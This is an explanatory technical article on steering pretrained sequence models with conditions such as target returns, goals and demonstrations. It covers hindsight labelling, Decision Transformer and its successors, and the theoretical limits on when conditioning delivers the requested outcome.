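# Steering pretrained sequence models with goals, target returns, constraints and demonstrations

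## How a sequence model is trained to act on a condition

A sequence model is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models do this with text. The same kind of network can learn from recordings of robots or of people playing video games to predict the next action, which a machine can then carry out. These recordings usually mix good and bad behaviour aimed at different goals, so a model that only continues them reproduces the mixture. A condition is an extra input that selects which behaviour to produce, such as a target score, a cost limit, an instruction, a picture of the desired result or an example. A user can change the behaviour by changing the condition, without changing the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

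Researchers have arrived at this method several times since 2019, under several names. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) groups the versions as "outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning", where the outcome may be a goal, a reward or a description in words. Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) uses a broader grouping. It includes Decision Transformer, a 2021 model that acts on a target score, and a routine step in building language models, where developers sample many answers, keep the ones that pass a check and train on those. Russo summarizes the shared idea as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed".

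### The basic terms

A robot fetching a cup from a kitchen counter receives an observation at each step, such as camera images and its joint positions, and takes an action. Its engineers score each step with a number, the reward. Handing over the cup might earn +10 and every other step −1, to discourage delay. A good run has four steps: drive to the counter (−1), grasp the cup (−1), drive back (−1), and hand it over (+10).

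A trajectory is the record of observations, actions and rewards from one such run, or episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, here 7. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. Here it is 7 at the start, 8 once the robot stands at the counter, then 9, then 10. If the cup slips on the way back and the episode ends there, the rewards are −1, −1 and −1, and the return is −3.

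A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The behaviour policy is whichever policy produced the recordings. It might be a person with a joystick, an earlier robot model, or a mixture of many people and models.

### Hindsight labelling

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, observe that any trajectory is a successful demonstration of reaching its final state. For example, a robot that set out for a cup but ended at the sink has shown one way to reach the sink. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) applies the same idea to returns, treating actions that lead to mediocre returns as optimal examples for a mediocre policy. Hindsight labelling is a procedure based on this idea.

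1. Record trajectories from some behaviour policy.
2. Attach to each trajectory a label for what it achieved.
3. Train the network to predict each recorded action from the situation and the label.
4. At run time, put the wanted outcome in the label's place and carry out the actions that the network produces.

The second step can be done in several ways. Ghosh and colleagues pair each situation with every later state in the trajectory and the number of steps needed to reach it, so a trajectory of 50 steps yields 1,225 training examples. *RvS* (2021) picks a later state at random or uses the average reward over the rest of the episode, and trains with the same loss in both cases. In the cup example, a return-to-go label at the counter would be 8 in runs that ended in delivery and −2 in runs that ended with a dropped cup.

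The third step is ordinary supervised learning. For a recorded action *a* in situation *s* with outcome label *ω*, the loss is −log π(a | s, ω), where π is the probability the network gave to that action. The loss is small when this probability is high and large when it is low. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) compares this loss with the one for copying an expert. This loss adds the label as a variable, and the data no longer have to come from an expert.

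Relabelling predates this use. Ghosh and colleagues trace it to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993, and a 2017 method, hindsight experience replay, made it popular. According to *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), hindsight experience replay recomputes the rewards for the new goal and then runs reinforcement learning, whereas goal-conditioned supervised learning drops the reward and imitates the relabelled trajectory. The trip to the sink then becomes a good example of going to the sink, and the loss doesn't reflect that it was a bad way to fetch a cup.

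### What the trained model computes

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, for every situation and label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, then, the output is P(a | s, ω): the probability that the behaviour policy took action *a* in situation *s*, given that outcome *ω* followed. Write β(a | s) for the behaviour policy. The probability that it takes *a* and that *ω* then follows splits in two ways:

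P(a, ω | s) = β(a | s) × P(ω | s, a)

P(a, ω | s) = P(ω | s) × P(a | s, ω)

The right-hand sides are equal, and dividing both by P(ω | s) gives

**P(a | s, ω) = β(a | s) × P(ω | s, a) ÷ P(ω | s)**

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given the outcome is the behaviour policy's probability of that action, times the probability of the outcome after that action, divided by the probability of the outcome in that situation. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive this for target returns in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the version for continuous returns, which replaces the two outcome probabilities with probability densities.

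Suppose the recordings contain 100 visits to the counter. In 20 of them the robot grasped the cup by the handle, and 18 of those ended in delivery. In the other 80 it grasped the rim, and 40 of those ended in delivery. The behaviour policy therefore grasps the handle with probability 0.2, the chance of delivery after a handle grasp is 0.9, and the overall chance of delivery from the counter is 0.58. By the identity, the probability of a handle grasp given delivery is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.31, and that of a rim grasp is about 0.69. Counting gives the same answer, since 18 of the 58 deliveries began with a handle grasp.

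So a model with "delivery" as its condition still grasps the rim more than two times in three, although the handle is plainly better. Deliveries rise from 58 percent to about 62. A robot that always took the handle would reach 90. Conditioning reweights the behaviour in the data, and no step in it looks for the best action. If no recording shows the robot scooping the cup up from below, β is zero for that action and the product is zero too, however well scooping would work. (A real network only approximates the identity. It generalises between similar situations and labels, and may give some probability to actions that the data lack.)

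Russo gives a more extreme example. Two slot machines pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the behaviour policy plays each half the time. Conditioning on a win raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is one percent of the available gain. Russo also proves that, at any single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the success chance across the behaviour policy's actions, divided by the square of its mean. For the cup, this is 7.6 percent, the increase from 58 to 62. Conditioning therefore makes a large difference only where the recorded actions vary and that variation affects the outcome.

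The other terms in the identity also carry assumptions. P(ω | s, a) is the chance of the outcome when the behaviour policy also makes all the later choices. It includes luck, which a model cannot reproduce by copying the actions that came before it. P(ω | s) measures coverage, or how often the data contain the requested outcome in situation *s*. Where coverage is zero, the identity is undefined and the result depends on how the network generalises. The situation *s* may also have to include more than the current camera image. Russo notes that it needs the history of the episode when several policies produced the recordings, because a skilled and a clumsy operator may act differently from the same spot.

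### Imitation, reward maximisation and planning

Plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains on the same loss without the label. On the cup data, the trained model would grasp the handle 20 percent of the time, as the behaviour policy did. Developers can improve on this by training only on the best trajectories, a method that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats together with conditioning. Keeping only the 58 deliveries gives the same split of 31 to 69, because filtering by an outcome and conditioning on it select the same examples. Filtering fixes the outcome before training, whereas a conditioned model also learns from the failures, under their own labels, and lets the user pick the outcome at run time.

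With conditioning, as with imitation, small errors add up over an episode and carry the robot into situations missing from the recordings, where its predictions are poor. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low error on recorded actions therefore does not guarantee success once the robot acts for itself.

Reward maximisation adjusts a policy until its expected return is as high as possible. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the return each action would bring if the robot took the best available action at every later step, then takes the action with the highest estimate. On the cup data, it would choose the handle every time. Russo shows that one small training step towards the success-conditioned policy points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, an early reward-maximising algorithm. Reward maximisation and success conditioning differ partly because REINFORCE then gathers new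 trials with the changed policy and repeats the process, while a model that learns from a fixed dataset applies a single reweighting.

Whether that reweighting can do harm depends on the baseline. Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, while Eysenbach and colleagues construct a problem in which outcome-conditioned training yields returns about 13 percent lower than before. Their baseline is a policy that was already acting on commands when it gathered the data. Training pooled its recordings without regard to which command had been in force, and this lowered returns. Conditioning improves on the pooled mixture, as Russo's result would suggest, but not by enough to make up for that loss.

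Planning methods choose actions at run time. Janner (2023), in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, describes planning as fitting a model that predicts the future, using it to predict the results of candidate action sequences, and selecting the sequence with the most desirable result. Planning and return conditioning can use the same network. Janner's Trajectory Transformer is a sequence model much like Decision Transformer, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't count it as a return-conditioned method because it searches over predicted futures. The distinction is less clear in Janner's later work, which builds the search into the generative model, so that sampling a trajectory and planning one become nearly the same operation.

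### Kinds of condition

The identity holds for any outcome that a label can describe. In practice, methods differ in where the labels come from and in how to check whether the model achieved the requested outcome.

| Condition | What the user supplies | Where training labels come from | How to check success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target return | A number, such as 7 for the cup | The sum of recorded rewards | Compare the achieved return with the number |
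| Quality or advantage label | "Good", or 5 out of 5 | Human ratings, or an estimate of how an action compares with the usual one | Measure success rate or speed, or collect new ratings |
| Cost limit | A maximum, such as two collisions | The sum of recorded costs | Add up the costs |
| Instruction in words | A sentence | People or models that describe the recordings | A person or a program judges the result |
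| Goal image | A picture of the desired scene | A later frame of the same recording | Compare the final scene with the picture |
| Demonstration | A recording of the task | Another recording of the same task | See whether the model does that task in its own scene |
| Target length | A number of steps or words | A count | A count |

Evaluators can test exactly whether a model achieved a requested return of 7 or stayed within a limit of two collisions, but not whether it achieved a requested quality of 5, because the rating scale depends on the judgment of the people who labelled the data. For quality, they can only check whether the label improved the behaviour.

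### When the condition enters training

A condition's effect depends on whether training included it, and at what stage. Some developers include it from the start. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions. The model began as a vision-language model that had not been trained on robot quality scores, but its robot training used them throughout. Besides the instruction, a training example can include the current subtask, images of the scene a little later, the length of the episode, a human quality score from 1 to 5 and a flag for mistakes. Training omits some of these at random so that the model also works when a user supplies only some of them. At run time, the team always requests quality 5 and no mistakes, and sets the length to the 15th percentile of recorded episodes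 for the task. A version without the length, quality and mistake labels did worse on every task in the comparison, most clearly in successes per hour.

Fine-tuning can also add a condition to a pretrained model. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, started from VPT, a model that had learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of footage and did not take goals as input. They picked random moments in recorded play, used a numerical summary of the 16 frames ending at each moment as the goal for the steps leading up to it, and trained VPT to predict the actions in those steps. This cost $60 in computing, and the resulting model completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. The model often ignored its goal and played as VPT would have until the team applied classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the condition's effect.

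In the remaining case the condition is only a prompt. A language model with no training beyond pretraining has seen no deliberate labels, and a phrase such as "a five-star review" steers it because similar phrases came before such reviews in its training text. These phrases can be false, whereas hindsight labelling attaches only outcomes that really occurred. A proof described as flawless on a web page may be bad, and a model that predicts text well will have learned to sometimes follow such a description with a bad proof. (Chat models belong with the fine-tuned ones, since their developers train them on instructions.) A new request can also come in a form the model was trained on. Ai and colleagues talked their robot step by step through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The task was new to the robot, but it had trained on short instructions of that kind.

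## Asking for a target return

A return is the cheapest label to attach in hindsight, because a program only has to add up the recorded rewards.

Most reinforcement learning methods predict the reward that actions will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) reverses this by taking the wanted reward as an input and predicting the action, which gives upside-down reinforcement learning its name. Each command combines an amount of reward with a time limit. Hindsight labelling supplies the examples, about half a million from one run of 1,000 steps. Schmidhuber also proposed commands that ask for "more than" some amount. Far more recordings satisfy such a command than match an exact figure, because a stretch of behaviour that earned 8 can serve as an example of "more than 4", "more than 6" and "more than 7".

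Kumar, Peng and Levine worked on the same idea at the same time. The agent in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* alternates between training on past attempts and making new ones, so it needs a rule for choosing the next target. They looked for the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay close to past behaviour. The solution leaves the behaviour for each return unchanged but sets high targets more often. It multiplies the past frequency of each return *Z* by exp(*Z*/β), where a smaller β favours high returns more strongly. To keep the network from ignoring the target, they let the target multiply the signals inside the network, which worked much better than adding it as another input. The method still performed well below the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

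### How Decision Transformer works

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained on a fixed set of recordings and collected no new ones. They used a transformer, the type of network behind GPT and other language models, and wrote each trajectory as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. For the four-step cup delivery, the sequence would be:

At the start, the target return is 7 and the robot drives to the counter. At the counter, the target is 8 and the robot grasps the cup. With the cup in the gripper, the target is 9 and the robot drives back. Beside the user, the target is 10 and the robot hands over the cup.

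The network predicts each action from earlier items only, so the return has to come before the action it should influence. The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of rewards because the action should depend on the reward still wanted, not the reward already received.

A separate layer converts each kind of item into a vector, and the model adds a learned code for the time step. The model reads the last *K* steps, or 3*K* items. Chen and colleagues set *K* to 20 for most of their simulated robots and to 30 or 50 for Atari games. In training, the model outputs an action at the position of each state. The loss is the usual −log loss for a choice among buttons, and the squared difference between the predicted and recorded commands for continuous motor commands.

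At run time, the model works in a loop:

1. Enter the target return and the starting state.
2. Run the network on the last *K* steps and carry out the action it outputs.
3. Observe the reward and the new state.
4. Subtract the reward from the target, add the new target and state to the sequence, and return to step 2 until the episode ends.

With an initial target of 7, the target becomes 8, 9, 10 and finally 0 over a smooth cup delivery. If the first grasp fails and adds an extra reward of −1, the target rises from 8 to 9 while the robot is still at the counter, where it can earn at most 8 more. Subtracting each reward from the target keeps the requested total fixed, so every setback raises the return that the remaining steps must earn, possibly beyond anything in the data. An unexpected bonus lowers the target, and the model may then reproduce weaker behavior than it is capable of.

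### A short path from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a path-finding task on a graph of 20 nodes joined by one-way links. Every step spent away from the goal node earns −1, so the return is minus the length of the path. The training data are 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each.

The model isn't given the length of the shortest path, so it also learns to predict the return-to-go. Chen and colleagues take its probability for each remaining path length *k*, multiply it by (11 − *k*)¹⁰, and sample a length from the result. The multiplier favors shorter lengths and is about 12 times larger for a length of 2 than for a length of 4, but a length with zero predicted probability is never sampled. The model then outputs an action for the sampled length.

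Suppose one recorded walk went A, B, C, D, goal, and another went E, B, goal. From B, the goal was three steps away in the first walk and one step away in the second. The multiplier gives more weight to the shorter length, so the model moves from B straight to the goal. Starting from A, it therefore arrives in two steps, along a path that neither recording contains. This works only if the network's prediction depends mainly on the current node and not on how the walk got there. The ordinary loop would have started at A with a target of −4, the only return recorded from there. At B the target would be −3, so the model would follow the longer walk.

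In the experiment, the model's paths were nearly as short as the best possible ones. About 16 percent were new combinations of recorded pieces (an example of stitching), and the rest copied a segment of a single walk. Chen and colleagues used the multiplier only in this experiment and set the target by hand in their main ones.

### The original results, and the same task without a transformer

Chen and colleagues tested the model on four Atari games, using 1 percent of the recorded play of an agent that had learned each game. They also used D4RL, a public collection of recorded control tasks. Its standard walking and running tasks use three simulated robots: a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker. For each robot, the "medium" dataset comes from a mediocre policy, "medium-replay" was recorded while training such a policy, and "medium-expert" mixes mediocre and expert runs. The main baseline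 was conservative Q-learning, a reward-maximising method that keeps its value estimates low to avoid overrating actions missing from the data.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| D4RL, average of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |

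On both scales, 0 is random play. A score of 100 is a professional player on Atari and an expert policy on D4RL.

Decision Transformer did especially well when rewards came late. When Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of the episode, its score on the hopper's medium-replay data fell only from 82.7 to 78.5, while conservative Q-learning's fell from 48.6 to 2.0. Q-learning has to pass information about a reward backwards through the episode one step at a time, whereas a return label gives Decision Transformer the total at every step.

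The lead on D4RL did not last. Chen and colleagues had taken the Q-learning scores from an earlier publication. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues reran the method for *RvS* on corrected versions of the datasets, and it averaged 80.6 on the same nine, ahead of Decision Transformer's 74.7. Imitating only the best 10 percent of trajectories averaged 74.0. (On Atari, where data were scarce, this kind of filtering did badly. It scored 28.5 on Breakout, so the weaker trajectories were useful to Decision Transformer there.)

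Emmons and colleagues also replaced the transformer with an ordinary network with two hidden layers that received only the current state and a target reward. It averaged 71.7 on the nine datasets, close to the transformer's score. They had to tune the network's size carefully to reach this score, and the prediction error on held-out recordings predicted return poorly. In a simulated kitchen, the returns of versions with almost the same error differed by a factor of up to 1.4.

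The type of condition mattered more than the architecture. In a set of mazes for a four-legged robot, the small network scored 25.6 with a target reward and 53.5 with the goal's location, while Decision Transformer scored 19.8. In the kitchen, the small network scored 1.0 with a target reward and 54.0 with a goal.

History can still help. When Chen and colleagues cut their model's input to the current step, its Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and its Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that earlier steps help to identify the policy behind a recording, which is close to Russo's point about skilled and clumsy operators. Emmons and colleagues tested only tasks where the input describes the robot's state directly, not games played from the screen. Both teams' tasks also involved little luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes the standard robot tasks as deterministic and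 Atari as nearly so.

### Choosing the number

A well-trained model given a low target will reproduce mediocre play, and a very high target lies outside the data. Even between these extremes, the right target can be hard to guess. Emmons and colleagues varied the target on the walker's medium-expert data, which contain one cluster of mediocre runs and one of expert runs. A target of 100 produced a score of about 70 and a target of 110 produced about 105, so a user who wanted 100 would have come closer by asking for 110. The model imitated one cluster or the other and could not produce anything in between.

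Researchers picked targets by judgment or by trial. Chen and colleagues used expert-level returns for most of the simulated robots but half that level for the half-cheetah, whose recordings had relatively low returns. They used roughly the highest recorded return for Breakout and Pong, and about five times the highest for Qbert and Seaquest. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for each task, arriving at values from 40 to 110. Tuning requires trial runs in the real task, and one purpose of learning from a fixed dataset is to avoid such runs, a problem Emmons and colleagues left open.

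Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, had the model suggest the number. They trained one network on 41 Atari games, each with its own scoring, using recordings that ranged from beginner to expert play. They placed the return after the observation in the sequence, so that the network could look at the screen and predict which returns were plausible. At every step, the procedure samples a target *R* with a probability proportional to

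**P(R | history) × exp(κ (R − R_low) ÷ (R_high − R_low))**

and then samples an action for that target. The first factor is the network's own prediction. The second favours high returns, with the same exponential form that Kumar and colleagues had derived. R_low and R_high are the lower and upper bounds on returns, and Lee and colleagues set κ to 10.

For example, suppose the model can represent returns from −20 to 100, and the network predicts a return of 20 with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.1. The exponential factor is about 12 times larger for 50 than for 20, so the procedure picks 50 about 57 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. It never picks 100, because the network gave that return no probability. This keeps the target high but plausible, and the target adjusts after a setback because the procedure samples a new one at every step.

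The resulting agent reached 126 percent of human-level performance, compared with 101 percent for the training data. Both figures are means that leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. The agent beat plain imitation with the same kind of network in 31 of the 41 games, though specialists trained on a single game still did better. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so small differences between models may be noise. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) says that predicting returns also improves the agent's internal representations of the game.

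The method avoids the problem of choosing a target, but the user can no longer ask for a particular return, only for good play.

### Achieved against requested return

Some users want a particular return. A game designer, for example, may want opponents of several skill levels. These users care about controllability, which is how closely the achieved return follows the requested one. Researchers measure it by running the model at many targets and plotting achieved return against requested return. Perfect control gives a diagonal line, and a model that ignores its target gives a flat one. The walker in the *RvS* experiment gave a step-shaped curve.

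Chen and colleagues drew such curves for Decision Transformer and found a strong correlation between target and achieved returns in every task. The match was almost perfect in Pong and for the half-cheetah and the walker on medium-replay data. In Seaquest, the model exceeded the highest recorded return when given a higher target.

Later measurements were less favourable. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, requested returns across the whole D4RL scale, ran each target 30 times and computed the root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved scores. Decision Transformer's gap on the half-cheetah medium data was 29.2. If requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that ignores them and always scores 50 has a gap of 28.9. On the medium-replay data, where Chen and colleagues had reported a near-perfect match, Decision Transformer's gap was 30.9. The range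 of requests may explain part of the disagreement, since a model can't follow requests far above what its data support.

### Checking each action against the target

In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to bring the achieved return closer to the target at run time. Their system, Doctor, trains one transformer to fill in hidden parts of recorded trajectories and to estimate the return that an action will lead to. Filling in the hidden parts teaches it to propose actions for a target.

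At each step, Doctor draws several targets close to the requested one and generates an action for each. It takes the action whose estimated return is closest to the requested target. If the requested target is 8 and the estimates for three candidates are 5.1, 7.6 and 9.2, it takes the second. Afterwards it subtracts the reward from the target, as Decision Transformer does.

Pei and colleagues prove a limit on the error of a single choice, but not of a whole episode. Let ρ be the distance from the request to the nearest true value among the candidates, and let ε be the largest error in the estimates. The chosen action's true value is then at most ρ + 2ε from the request. The limit includes ε twice because the estimates can make the nearest candidate seem farther from the request than it is and the chosen candidate seem closer. Generating more candidates reduces ρ if some of them have values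 near the request, but it does not reduce ε.

To make the task harder, Pei and colleagues removed the highest-return trajectories from the hopper and walker medium-replay data. Where few trajectories remained, Decision Transformer's achieved returns strayed from the requested ones, and Doctor's stayed closer. On the medium datasets, switching off Doctor's value check raised the average gap between requested and achieved return from 16.2 to 26.2 for the half-cheetah, from 10.4 to 12.9 for the hopper and from 12.0 to 28.6 for the walker. These are averages of three training runs that varied a good deal, so the check's small benefit on the hopper is uncertain. Doctor is slightly slower, taking 0.013 seconds per inference against 0.010 for Decision Transformer.

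Low target returns are still hard to hit. In a maze where the robot earns more by staying near a goal, Doctor got returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2 when asked for 10, 40 and 80. One possible reason is that its value estimates are skewed towards good play after the current action. Early in an episode, a single action would then barely change the estimate, and every candidate action may have an estimated return too high for a request of 10.

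### Training the model to respect the order of targets

Yang and Zhang change the training instead. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a penalty when a higher target leads to a worse action. It shifts the target up or down by a random amount, then compares the actions chosen before and after the shift using a Q-function, which estimates the return that follows an action. For example, if raising the target from 8 to 9 lowers the estimated return of the chosen action from 6.0 to 5.5, the penalty is 0.5. If the estimate rises, there is no penalty.

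The penalty concerns only the order of the actions. A model whose achieved return rose from 40 to just 45 as the target rose from 0 to 100 would satisfy it, so the usual imitation loss is still needed to match each target to the right amount of return. A Q-function learned only from the recorded behaviour gives weak guidance, so Yang and Zhang train it partly on actions that the model produces for raised targets. For extremely high targets, their analysis shows that the model chooses whichever action has the highest estimated value, which exposes it to errors in the estimates.

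The comparison includes DC, a 2024 variant of Decision Transformer, and two methods, QT and QCS, that use a Q-function to push the model towards valuable actions. The figures below are averages over the nine D4RL datasets.

| Method | Best score | Gap between requested and achieved score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| DC | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
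| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS score well but offer the least control of the five methods. Both push towards high-value actions whatever the target, so a user who asks for a poor performance still gets a good one. On the walker's medium-expert data, QT's gap was 63.7, while a policy that always scored 100 would have a gap of about 58. Q-ALIGN DT reduced the gap to 1.2 on the half-cheetah's medium-expert data, but only to 17.8 on its medium-replay data. A sixth method, RADT, which changes the network so that the target has more influence, had smaller gaps than Q-ALIGN DT on two of the three hopper datasets. Part of Q-ALIGN DT's advantage comes from an added convolution layer, without which its average gap on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 14.2.

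Yang and Zhang then used the target return alone to control speed. The half-cheetah earns reward for running forward, minus a penalty for effort, so a higher return usually means a faster run. They gave models trained only on the medium-expert recordings a new task, running at a specified velocity, and calculated the target return from that velocity by linear interpolation. In this task, returns closer to zero are better. Q-ALIGN DT averaged −142, Decision Transformer −765 and QCS −1,299. One method trained on the velocity task itself reached −39 when given a short expert demonstration and −188 without demonstrations.

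The earlier models failed because the half-cheetah's speed hardly changed with the target return. Q-ALIGN DT succeeded partly because the half-cheetah's return is closely tied to its speed. When very different behaviours earn the same return, a target return cannot select among them, even if the achieved return closely tracks the target.

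## When the requested outcome is, and is not, delivered

A model can learn its training data perfectly and still not deliver what a user requests. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba show this with a one-step gambling task. The data come from a policy that takes each of three actions a third of the time.

| Action | Return | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 or −15, at even odds | −5 |
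| Second | 1 or −6, at even odds | −2.5 |
| Third | Always 1 | 1 |

Suppose a user asks for a return of 5. In the training data, only the first action ever returned 5, so the model takes it every time and averages −5. This is worse than the random policy that generated the data, which averaged −2.17.

Setting the target return to 1 works better, but the model still does poorly. The third action always returned 1 and the second did so half the time, so a third of the recordings with a return of 1 contain the second action. The model copies these proportions, so its average return is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5), or about −0.17. More data would only bring the model closer to these figures, and no target makes it take the third action every time.

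Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. The loss from asking for 5 is consistent with this proof. If success means a return of exactly 5, the rate rose from one in six to one in two. The average fell because making a return of 5 more likely is a different aim from raising the average. Russo illustrates the difference with 100 slot machines. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, with payouts mostly near 0 or 1, and one reliably pays about 0.9. Conditioning on a fairly high payout picks out the good machine. If the threshold is very high, the erratic machines reach it more often than the good one, and the average payout drops below that of the behaviour policy.

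A safe alternative is to rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and mark each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. Conditioning on success cannot lower the average return, but on the gambling task it raises the average only from −2.17 to −1.69.

### When a request is reliable

Paster and colleagues prove a condition under which requests are reliable. Let *h* be the history of the episode up to the latest action, *s′* the next state and *z* the requested outcome. The condition is that, throughout the data,

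**P(s′ | h, z) = P(s′ | h)**

The condition requires that knowing the outcome was reached gives no extra information about how the environment's random transitions turned out. The gambling task violates this condition because the chance of winning after the first action is one half, but among recordings with a return of 5 it is 1.

In the proof, the probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities and transition probabilities. The model takes its action probabilities from recordings that reached *z*. Under the condition, the environment's usual transition probabilities match the ones in those recordings. The model's episodes therefore follow the same distribution as the recordings, so they all reach *z* too.

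The theorem has three other premises. The outcome must occur in the data from the starting state, since otherwise there is nothing to copy. The model's action probabilities must be exact. The model must also read the whole history.

An early draft of the theorem lacked this last premise, and Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in *Dichotomy of Control*. In an environment with no randomness, an agent makes two moves, each left or right, and the outcome is whether the moves match. Asked for matching moves, a model without memory goes left or right with equal probability each time, so its moves differ half the time. A model with memory repeats its first move. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, although models without memory worked well in their experiments.

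The theorem's claim that the condition is also necessary has exceptions. Suppose chance decides whether the cup robot finds the counter clear or cluttered. Its operators chose the right actions 90 percent of the time at a clear counter and 10 percent at a cluttered one, and the right actions always deliver the cup. A delivery is then evidence that the counter was clear, which violates the condition. But a model asked for delivery copies the right actions in both cases and always succeeds. A request becomes unreliable when it depends on luck that no later action in the data can make up for.

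Text generation doesn't involve this kind of luck, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token (a word or part of one). Russo notes that a model imitating successful texts therefore passes through the same states as those texts.

### What randomness, rarity and length cost

Small amounts of randomness need not ruin a request. Brandfonbrener and colleagues assume that each step earns between 0 and 1, and that the target falls by each reward received, as in Decision Transformer's loop. They then prove, for averages over starting states, that

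**requested return − achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²**

Here ε, the measure of randomness, is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result. Coverage, α, is the probability that the behaviour policy earns the requested return from the starting state where that probability is lowest. *H* is the number of steps.

If ε is zero, the shortfall is zero for any return that the data contain. For an episode of 10 steps, with ε at 0.0001 and α at 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.12 out of a possible 10. The other two terms can make this much worse:

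- **Rarity.** With α at 0.001, the limit rises to about 10, which guarantees nothing. When few recordings reach an outcome, flukes may account for most of those that do.
- **Length.** With 100 steps and α back at 0.1, the limit is 12 out of a possible 100. The square appears because a departure can happen at any of *H* steps and cost up to *H* in reward.

This is a worst case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give problems that come within a constant factor of it. In one, the better action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.1, but the behaviour policy takes the better action only 10 percent of the time. (They use a general ε in place of 0.1.) The two actions therefore produce a return of 1 equally often in the data. When asked for 1, the model chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. That is better than the behaviour policy's 0.18 but well below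 the 0.9 from always taking the better action. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, does not help.

Coverage can also fail in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two routes. On the better route, each right move earns 1, but the behaviour policy makes it only one time in ten. On the other, each right move earns 0.5, and the behaviour policy makes it half the time. Any return that both routes can produce is more common on the worse route, so asking for it favours that route. Only a return above *H*/2, where *H* is the number of steps, identifies the better route, and the number of recordings needed to see such a return grows as 10 to the power *H*/2. For 20 steps, that is 10 billion. A value-based method such as Q-learning needs only examples of the individual moves, not a whole good episode.

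An experiment with a simulated point moving on a plane shows the same effect. The data came from a random walk, and the point earned 1 per step inside a goal region. In one version, it also lost 1 per step in a ring around the goal. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few or no recordings had a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never achieved a positive return. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, these models did well, though worse than implicit Q-learning, a value-based method.

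Value-based methods also have data requirements. When trained on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods in the comparison. The value-based methods improved when trained on 5,000 expert recordings.

### Joining two recordings

Suppose reaching place C gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any reward. Some recordings go from A to B and turn back, and others start at B and go on to C. Together they contain a route from A to C, but using it requires stitching the A-to-B part of one recording to a recording that goes from B to C.

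A return-conditioned model has no good target at A. Every recording that starts there has a return of 0, so the data contain no example of a return of 1 from A. With a target of 0, the model goes to B, receives no reward, and keeps the target of 0. It then turns back, as the recordings did. To reach C, it would need a target of 0 at A and 1 at B, but the ordinary loop only subtracts rewards from the target. Chen and colleagues' random-walk experiment avoided this problem by choosing a new target at every node.

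Changing the target at B may still not be enough for a model that reads the history, because no recording shows a robot going from A to B and then to C. Q-learning avoids this problem because it learns that B is worth 1, and therefore that moving from A to B is worth 1.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether neural networks get round this by generalising. In their easier dataset, every recording that began at the starting position moved up towards a second set of recordings, which led to the goal. The small network from *RvS*, which receives only the current state, did almost as well as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely. The harder dataset added recordings that went from the starting position in the wrong direction, and the small network failed too. It had succeeded on the easier dataset by following the most common behaviour until it reached a place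 where the target made a difference.

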